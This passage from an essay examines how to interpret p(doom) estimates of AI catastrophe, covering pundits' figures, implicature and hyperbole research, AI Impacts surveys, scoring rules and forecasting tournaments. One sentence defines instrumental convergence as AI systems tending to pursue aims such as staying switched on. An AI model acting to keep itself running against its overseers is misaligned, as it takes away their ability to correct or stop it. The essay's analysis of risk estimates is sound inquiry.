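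But the yearly risk is uncertain. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody finds a reliable method of control, p(doom) can't be much above 99 per cent, however many years go by. Yampolskiy seems to accept this. Asked on Digital Disruption why he didn't say 100, he answered, "I could be wrong", and said there might be a mistake in one of his proofs. He also saw a tiny chance that people would decide to build only narrow tools. At 99.999999 per cent, the combined chance of all these possibilities would have to be one in a hundred million, although mathematicians find mistakes in published proofs far more often than that.

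He gave a simpler explanation in September 2026, when the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked whether he had changed his 99 per cent. He replied that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the separate nines were not connected to any property of a model. The percentage is therefore his way of telling people who ask for a number that control is impossible. It also assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. This assumption makes the figure easier to reconcile with his campaign for a permanent ban, since someone who gave a ban even a 5 per cent chance of success could not put the overall risk above 95 per cent.

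The same host asked Yampolskiy how he could describe the worst case without causing fear and paralysis. Yampolskiy answered that fear and paralysis among the people developing superintelligence "is what we hope for". LeCun, who wants nearly the opposite, told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are frightening the public and harming the industry. Both men therefore have a reason to prefer a memorable number to a careful one, although each seems to believe the view behind his number.

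### "More than zero"

Altman answered "more than zero" in October 2025 and added that the risk was big enough to take seriously. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said much the same in February 2024, calling the risk worth researching very carefully.

Taken literally, "more than zero" rules out only zero. Both LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree with it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes being relevant and giving as much information as the conversation needs. When the literal meaning falls short of that, they look for a further point the speaker could have been trying to make, which Grice called an implicature.

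Listeners can find an implicature by considering what the speaker could have said instead. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* gives the example of a boy who caught three crabs. On one theory, "three" literally means "at least three", and listeners conclude that he didn't catch four because the speaker would have said so. Someone who hears Altman say "more than zero" can similarly reason that he would have said "more than 10 per cent" if he thought the risk was that high, so his estimate must be lower.

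Someone else could just as reasonably conclude that the risk is high, because people don't usually point out that a risk is more than zero unless it is large enough to matter. The day after Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, Scribner wrote that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of it.

A listener's conclusions should also depend on what the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) treat listeners as working backwards from the words to the speaker's knowledge and intentions. In one experiment, a woman said that some of her three letters contained cheques. Participants tended to conclude that not all three did if she had opened all of them, but not if she had opened only two. Similarly, if Altman has no precise figure in mind, his failure to give a higher one doesn't suggest that he thinks the risk is low.

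Altman's remark that the risk is big enough to take seriously doesn't reveal much about how likely he thinks it is. Someone at LeCun's upper limit could say the same, since even a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is worth taking seriously. Altman's older remarks don't settle the question either. In 2015 he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. That was probably a joke, but read literally it means more than 50 per cent. Fortune (2023) quotes him describing the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", which describes how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is.

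Speakers can also cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* gives the example "Pat has three children and possibly four." Altman could likewise say that his p(doom) is more than zero, and indeed more than 30 per cent. That flexibility is useful to a chief executive whose investors, employees and regulators are listening, but "more than zero" is also the natural answer for someone who thinks the risk is real and has no idea how big it is.

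### How listeners interpret an implausible number

If a friend complains that it took a million years to get a table at a restaurant, nobody thinks she is reporting the time. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, built a mathematical model of how listeners work out what such a speaker means. It has three steps:

1. An imaginary literal listener believes whatever number she hears. If a kettle "cost $1,000", she believes that it did, and infers that the buyer probably felt overcharged because most people would.
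2. A speaker chooses words with that literal listener in mind. The speaker may want to convey the price, a feeling about the price, or both, and prefers words that convey the part that matters. Words that take more effort are less attractive.
3. The real listener works backwards. He considers every combination of price, feeling and goal, and asks how likely each one was to begin with and how likely it was to produce the words he heard.

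In symbols, the last step is:

P(price, feeling | words) ∝ P(price) × P(feeling | price) × Σ P(goal) × P(words | price, feeling, goal)

where the sum runs over the speaker's possible goals.

Suppose that a kettle costs either $50 or $1,000, and that the listener starts out 99 per cent sure it was $50. He thinks that 20 per cent of people who pay $50 feel overcharged, and 90 per cent of those who pay $1,000. The three goals are equally likely, and both prices are equally easy to say. A speaker who wants to convey the price, alone or with the feeling, always states it truthfully. One who only wants to convey that she feels overcharged says "$1,000" with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent, because that number gets her feeling across better. (For someone who doesn't feel overcharged, the same rule gives 11 per cent.)

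After hearing "$1,000", the listener is still 90 per cent sure that the kettle cost $50, but his probability that the speaker feels overcharged has risen from 21 to 68 per cent. He has treated a false statement about the price as good evidence of how the speaker feels.

Real people do something similar. Kao and colleagues asked 120 Americans to read short scenes in which someone had bought a kettle, a watch or a laptop and a friend asked whether it was expensive. The buyer named a price between about $50 and about $10,000, and participants rated how likely various true prices were. They were more likely to hear exaggeration when the stated price was implausible for the item, such as $1,000 for a kettle rather than for a laptop. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.97.

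In a second experiment, 160 people learned both the true price and what the buyer had said. For the same true price, they thought the buyer was more likely to feel overcharged if he had exaggerated. This is good evidence that people hear an implausible number as expressing a feeling. On this account, Booch's oxygen comparison conveys scorn about as clearly as claiming to have waited a million years conveys impatience.

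The experiments also suggest why a string of nines may mislead people. Participants interpreted sharp numbers such as 1,001 more exactly than round ones such as 1,000. In the model, this is because a sharp number takes more effort to say, so a speaker who uses one probably has a reason. Someone who hears 99.999999 per cent may likewise assume that Yampolskiy calculated it, although he says the individual nines don't measure anything. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest hyperbole, which nobody is meant to take literally, from a dishonest kind that emphasises something that may not be true. A joke about adding nines may be honest hyperbole to a podcast host who understands the joke, but mislead someone who reads only the number in a headline.

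### When nobody agrees on what is implausible

Kao and colleagues' model works because people share a rough idea of what kettles cost. The researchers measured this by asking 30 other people how likely various prices were. When they made every price equally likely in the model instead, its results no longer matched how people recognised exaggeration.

The kettle example shows why. If the listener starts out thinking that $50 and $1,000 are equally likely, the same calculation leaves him 92 per cent sure that the kettle really cost $1,000. He takes the figure as a plain report, while the first listener took it as a complaint.

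To interpret a p(doom) figure, listeners have to judge which credences a speaker could plausibly hold, and they disagree about this. Someone who knows several researchers at 95 per cent may take Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent as a sincere estimate and Andreessen's zero as contempt. Someone who has never met anybody above 1 per cent will probably hear panic in Yampolskiy's figure, and may think Andreessen's is ordinary good sense. Nobody can settle the matter by looking up the true figure.

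The experiments also used a different kind of question. A friend asked whether the item was expensive, which invites an opinion. Interviewers who ask for a p(doom) want a probability, so listeners have less reason to expect the answer to express a feeling.

Lina Khan's p(doom) of about 15 per cent can sound hopeful or terrifying, depending on the listener's starting point. She gave the figure when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, reportedly after saying that she had to stay an optimist and would lean towards the lower end. If so, she chose the number partly to suit an attitude, and among AI safety researchers it does sound fairly hopeful. But PauseAI lists it right next to one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and hearing 15 per cent from an official would terrify a member of the public who had never thought about AI risk.

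Senators reportedly asked the same question at a closed forum on AI risk in December 2023, where the guests included people from AI companies, universities, an investment firm and safety groups. A senator with no firm idea of what a normal answer would be, like someone who doesn't know what kettles cost, had no good way to tell an estimate from an exaggeration and might reasonably have taken every number literally.

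### Extreme numbers that people really believe

An odd-looking number is only weak evidence that the speaker is exaggerating, because people are often almost certain of things, and rightly so. Someone who buys one ticket in a lottery with 300 million tickets should be more than 99.999999 per cent sure that it will lose, because she knows how many tickets there are and how the winner is drawn. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, which is a good reason to think that Yampolskiy and Andreessen are overconfident. But overconfident people still believe what they say, so if Yampolskiy is convinced that controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion, a figure close to 100 per cent is a fairly accurate report of his belief, even if the belief is wrong.

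People's answers to follow-up questions are more informative than the number itself. Yampolskiy has explained where his figure came from, said what it assumed and admitted that he might be mistaken. People do this when they expect to defend what they have asserted, which suggests that the core of his claim is sincere even though the extra nines are not a measurement. Booch's image of molecules offers much less to question, since nobody would take it for a calculation.

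Someone could ask a speaker who says zero what would change his mind. If Andreessen can name any evidence that would make him take an AI catastrophe seriously, his credence is not exactly zero, and he could try to say what it is. A speaker might also be more careful if someone were scoring his forecasts, because under some scoring rules the penalty for a mistaken zero is unlimited.

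## The 5 per cent median: figures given anonymously in surveys

Andreessen and Yampolskiy knew that people would repeat their figures with their names attached. A researcher who answers an anonymous survey can't impress anyone or annoy investors with the answer. If people chose their p(doom) mainly to please an audience, their figures should change a good deal when they answer anonymously.

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, the dinner host who would only say between 10 and 90 per cent. In October 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and offered to pay them to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who did.

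Respondents first had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last column below comes from the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025).

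| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

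The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. About one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 per cent or more, so Amodei's 25 per cent would place him roughly in the top tenth, while Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent would be quite ordinary.

Figures of around 10 per cent are common among anonymous survey respondents, who get no public credit for them, and this is hard to explain if such figures are only signals. The surveys are weak evidence about any particular speaker, though, because nobody asked the same people both in public and in private. Well-known estimates would tend to be higher than the survey median even if everyone were sincere, since very worried people have more reason to speak up.

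Anonymity could also push figures up. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about a smaller survey, guessed that publicity selects for lower estimates. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press is consistent with that guess. The commenter also wondered whether knowing who was running the survey had influenced respondents, which anonymity doesn't prevent.

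AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) covers the 2024 round. Alexander cited this survey against the idea of a corporate plot, reporting that over half of respondents put extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The first figure may not be an increase on 2023, because he doesn't say which wording it comes from, and 51 per cent had already answered 10 per cent or more when the 2023 question mentioned loss of control.

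### Do the answers fit together?

Extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the whole category. But respondents' median and mean estimates for it were higher. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. Even so, with groups this large, a gap of 3.2 points between the means would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction.

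Eric Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern in 1993, when people offered more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. A specific story is easier to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely.

The other comparison is odder, because nearly everyone answered both kinds of question. Their mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9 per cent, against 14 to 19 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, which most people would call extremely bad. A reader of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that the answers are consistent if some respondents think disempowerment would be good. Another possible explanation is that respondents gave the worst outcome a lower number because their five answers had to add up to 100.

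The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within that time, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline.

### Who chose to answer

Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey. If worried people were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that the wording of the extinction question promotes the fear it is supposed to measure.

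In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered what would follow if researchers concerned about the risk were three times as likely to respond as the rest. The roughly 40 per cent of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similar would then represent only about 20 per cent of the field (more exactly, 18 per cent). The same bias would mean that the median for the whole field was below 5 per cent.

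AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent.

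That last result is good evidence that committed worriers don't produce the 5 per cent median. But it also makes the median harder to treat as a considered view, because some of these people could not remember ever thinking about the subject and still gave the same figure as everyone else. For them, "5 per cent" may just be a natural way to write "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone presumably often choose other work.

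A few people also decide whether to take part for political reasons. In 2024 AI Impacts let researchers who declined the survey say why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. If some people stay out to influence the published result, others may well answer with the same aim. Changing one of 1,321 answers from 0 to 100 moves the mean by less than a tenth of a point and usually leaves the median unchanged, but respondents may still try, just as people vote in elections that one vote rarely decides.

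### Knowing the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent of participants had never heard of it or knew only the name. The participants least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with such ideas.

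Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. But the correlation between knowing the concepts and worrying could just as well arise because worried people read more about the danger, or because both the vocabulary and the worry come with belonging to a group. Hardly anyone outside AI safety has heard of "instrumental convergence", so knowing that term is a better sign of belonging than knowing "p(doom)".

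The sample makes it harder to choose between these explanations. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average response to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Even a group that small can create much of a correlation by itself when its views are so far from everyone else's.

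A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their answers change. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

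The median moved from the "40–60%" answer to "60–80%". 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved up and nobody moved down, and the group's average rose by about 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

Many of the newcomers probably had no friends in AI safety to please, so their answers suggest that an hour of argument can raise a person's figure without any lasting social reward. But there was no comparison group that heard a sceptic, or heard nothing. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to report more worry, even in an anonymous poll. The poll was also taken the same evening, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

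The Harvard audience's high starting point also needs explaining, since AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent to almost the same question. The audience answered more than two years later, had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and was told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. They also had to pick one of seven ranges. Only one of these lay below 5 per cent, and someone with no opinion might well pick the middle one, "40–60% (roughly a coin flip)".

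### Percentages, odds and "fifty-fifty"

People's answers can depend enormously on the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in different ways. In the alternative version, as AI Impacts describes it, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1-in-X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million.

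Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent thinks it is 15,000 times as likely as the lightning death in the example, while someone who puts it at 1 in 20 million thinks it is 67 times less likely.

Most of these people may have had no credence to report because they had never thought about the question. They would then have made up an answer on the spot from the cues in the survey, which were a scale from 0 to 100 in one format and a reference to lightning in the other. Alternatively, they may have had a rough view that one of the formats distorted. Percentages make tiny chances awkward to express, because most people think in whole numbers. The "1-in-X" format makes 80 per cent awkward to express and encourages people to write a large number.

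The test both changed the format and added the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. A better test would ask the same people both questions, point out any mismatch in their answers and ask them to resolve it. Someone who quickly settled on "about 1 in 1,000" and gave a similar answer a month later probably had something like a credence that one format had distorted. That would be less likely if they just went with their answer to whichever question came last.

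AI Impacts doubts that this problem affects its own survey much. A respondent who meant 0.0001 per cent but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or more, and those figures are unlikely to all be failed attempts to express a minuscule one. These are good arguments against treating "5" as a rounding error, but they don't rule out that people made the figure up on the spot, since people can make up a 20 as easily as a 5.

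AI Impacts also points out that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. If seeing examples of rare events led people to correct an overestimate, those who had thought harder would presumably have come across such examples and lowered their figures. This is a fair point, but people who find the danger silly have little reason to keep thinking about it, so those who have thought a lot may have been more worried to begin with.

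Survey results can be distorted when people say "50 per cent" to mean "I don't know". In "Fifty-Fifty = 50%?" (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people often use the number like the phrase "it's fifty-fifty", to express uncertainty rather than a probability of one half. Surveys therefore tend to contain more 50s than the neighbouring answers would suggest. When American teenagers estimated their chance of dying within a year, many said 50 per cent, and the average answer was almost 20 per cent. The true rate was around one in a thousand.

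A small share of such answers can distort the mean. Suppose that a tenth of the 1,321 researchers who answered the plainest extinction question typed 50 to say "I don't know". Leaving them out would lower the mean from 16.2 to 12.4 per cent, but the median would barely change. If a tenth of the answers are removed, all from above the median, the new median is the answer that was at the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer is also 5 per cent across the three extinction questions combined. The median is therefore the safer figure to quote, and anyone who quotes the mean should say how many people answered 50.

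### Cheering for a side

Anonymity also allows expressive responding, in which people give answers they don't believe because they enjoy supporting their side. Political scientists have tried to measure it in American surveys by paying respondents for correct answers or by asking questions whose wrong answer is plainly absurd.

John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Some respondents could earn money for correct answers. Payment shrank the gap between the parties by more than half in the first experiment and by about 60 per cent in the second. In the second experiment, the gap shrank by about 80 per cent when people could also earn a smaller sum for saying they didn't know. Much of the apparent disagreement seems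 to have come from people who didn't know the answer and gave one that favoured their party.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015) ran similar experiments on the state of the economy, using nationally representative samples. Paying respondents for accuracy significantly narrowed the partisan gap, as did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately.

Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked some of them which picture had more people in it. Obama's crowd was plainly larger. Only 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of non-voters chose the wrong picture, compared with 15 per cent of Trump voters. Trump voters could hardly have been misinformed about a picture in front of them, so most of their extra errors were probably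 a way of showing support for him.

Later work makes it risky to generalise from these results. Adam Berinsky (2018) tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers to questions about political rumours, including the one that Obama is a Muslim, and found very little change. Apparently most people who endorsed the rumours believed them. Respondents paid for accuracy may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, whatever they think themselves. And the striking figure of 15 per cent still means that 85 per cent of Trump voters gave an answer that did not help their side.

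Researchers could easily adapt the crowd experiment to AI risk. They could show people two bars from the AI Impacts surveys, in which the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14 per cent in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023, and ask which year's figure was higher, without saying what result they might prefer. If very worried people answered "2023" more often than everyone else, they would be giving a false answer to support their side. Researchers could test sceptics in the same way with a result that had gone up. This would at least show whether either camp contains people who will say something plainly false about AI out of loyalty. It wouldn't show that their p(doom) figures were insincere, because a person can misreport a chart for that reason and still report her credence honestly.

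A "don't know" option would be even simpler. Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that it matters a great deal whether people can admit ignorance without feeling disloyal to their side. If a third of AI researchers chose "don't know" on the extinction question, the 5 per cent median would describe only the other two thirds.

### An audience of one

Even when nobody else will ever see her answer, a respondent may care what it says about her.

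George Quattrone and Amos Tversky showed how this can work in 1984. They had students hold their arms in very cold water, then told some that people with healthy hearts could tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and others that healthy people could tolerate it for less time. The students couldn't improve their hearts by changing how long they kept their arms in the water. But when they repeated the test after exercising, their times tended to change in whichever direction was supposed to indicate good health, and most denied having tried to change them.

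A researcher who sees herself as willing to face unpleasant facts may feel that 20 per cent is right, while a colleague who prides himself on ignoring hype may feel that 1 per cent is. Neither is performing for anybody else, and both would probably be offended by the suggestion that their self-image had influenced their answer. An anonymous survey can't detect that influence.

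## Figures given under scoring: forecasting tournaments

Anonymity removes the audience but doesn't give anybody a reason to be accurate. Forecasting tournaments are meant to provide one by paying people according to how well their figures match what happens. Whether this works depends on the formula. Suppose a tournament pays each forecaster one dollar times the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Mara thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. If she says so, she can expect 52 cents (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, she can expect 60 cents.

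Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating exactly what she believes. The logarithmic score is one such rule. It charges her minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. These are the charges for LeCun's upper limit, the bottom of Hinton's range and Yampolskiy's highest figure:

| Stated p(doom) | Charge if no catastrophe comes by the deadline | Charge if one does |
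|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 99.999999% | 18.4 | 0.00000001 |

If Mara's credence in a catastrophe is *c* and she states *r*, her expected charge is

−*c* ln *r* − (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *r*)

which is lowest when *r* = *c*. With a credence of 10 per cent, she can expect to pay 0.33 if she says 10, 0.47 if she says 1 and 0.69 if she says 50.

If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, Yampolskiy's figure will score very badly, but Hinton's and LeCun's will score almost the same. Someone who had thought those two figures equally likely to be right should then favour LeCun's by only about 53 per cent to 47.

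Extinction causes a worse problem, because nobody would be left to face the charge of 9.2 or 2.3. If Mara considers only the charges she would be alive to face, the first term drops out of the formula, and the rest is lowest at *r* = 0 whatever she believes. The same rule that encourages honest forecasts about rain therefore rewards anyone who reasons this way for saying that extinction is impossible. Tournaments can partly avoid this by asking about catastrophes that most people would survive.

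The Brier score, another proper rule, sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It gives people little reason to be careful with small probabilities. If Mara's credence is 1 per cent and she says 0.1 per cent, her average penalty rises by 0.00008, out of a maximum of 1. Under the logarithmic score, it would rise by 0.014. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists this weak incentive among the obstacles to good forecasts of existential risk, since much of the disagreement is about probabilities below 1 per cent.

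### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, according to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's summaries. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions about events less than two years away. The others were experts, many of them on AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they wrote out their reasons, read other people's and revised their figures. The institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

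The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. The last row of this table covers AI alone, and "experts" in that row means the AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

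The AI experts' 3 per cent is far below the figures that Hinton and Amodei give in interviews, but it covers only extinction.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. They find this less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong, than if participants weighed the evidence methodically. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

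An honest worrier could easily produce the same pattern of forecasts, though, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. A sceptic who says 0.01 per cent about the year 2100 is also as safe from embarrassment as a worrier who says 50 per cent.

Participants have offered more mundane explanations. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback could take more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details of the question. A superforecaster thought the arguments had largely stopped after two weeks because the organisers spread them over 59 questions.

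Another participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22 per cent, suspected that others had taken a 10 per cent estimate in the background materials as the "doomer" opinion and hadn't wanted to look crazier than that. If so, they were adjusting their figures because of what readers might think of them, even though those readers mostly knew them only by a username.

The institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they began. The final median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent among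 the sceptics.

But the two groups were much closer in their forecasts over a thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a severe fall in population or very low well-being at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Much of what looked like a disagreement between optimists and pessimists was about timing. Anyone who heard only the 0.12 and 20 per cent figures would probably have missed this.

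### Predicting what other people will predict

Researchers can't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers instead. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend, researchers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams, ask each team to predict the other's median, and can score the answers within days. The teams can't confer, so a forecaster has little to base her prediction on except the evidence that the other team will also be reading. Her best guess about their median should therefore be close to her best guess about the truth.

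The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice wins. A sensible reader therefore ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

Suppose Mara's own credence is 20 per cent and she expects the other team's median to be 2 per cent. She can honestly answer 2 per cent, and should, because the question is about the other team, but it would be misleading to report that figure as her p(doom). Forecasters could also all write 5 per cent because each expects the others to write the number everybody has heard. They would all score perfectly whatever the evidence suggested, and a forecaster who had made an important discovery would score worse if she used it in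 her answer.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock know about this problem. They want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, and would trust reciprocal scores only where those scores also help predict outcomes that researchers can check. They report that reciprocal accuracy and accuracy on checkable outcomes are highly correlated, at least over short periods.

In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This pattern could appear even if the low figures are no more trustworthy than the high ones. If everyone assumes that other people think roughly as they do, those closest to the group's median will predict others' views best, regardless of who is right about AI. More than half the participants were superforecasters, who mostly gave low figures, so this effect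 alone could explain the result.

The bonuses depended on predictions about other people, so participants were not paid for being right about 2100, but they also had no obvious financial reason to move their own figures for 2100 towards the group's. That makes it easier to believe that the figures were sincere.

### When the short-range questions came due

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

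| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on whether language models kept improving quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than four. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a little under 4 to 1. Together, the four would favour them by about 65 to 1 only if they were independent.

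On other subjects the experts did worse. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more. They had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters had predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps the experts expect more from technology in general, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

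Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. This partly answers Shendruk's argument in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that combining the tournament's extinction figures just turns many baseless numbers into one. Combining forecasts works when people have some relevant knowledge and make different mistakes. The resolved questions show that forecasters met both conditions for events a few years away, but can't show whether they do for extinction.

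The institute also looked for correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risk by 2100. All were close to zero, so more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give higher or lower p(doom) figures.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found a similar pattern to earlier scoring. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The group with the most to gain from excitement about AI therefore gave some of the best forecasts of its abilities, which is a reason not to dismiss company leaders' figures because of their interest alone.

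Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. He gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and it solved one in September 2026. The median AI researcher in a late 2024 survey expected this around 2054. Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the year's best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters were less accurate on computer security tasks, where they expected 62 per cent and AI reached 82.

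### AI systems as forecasters

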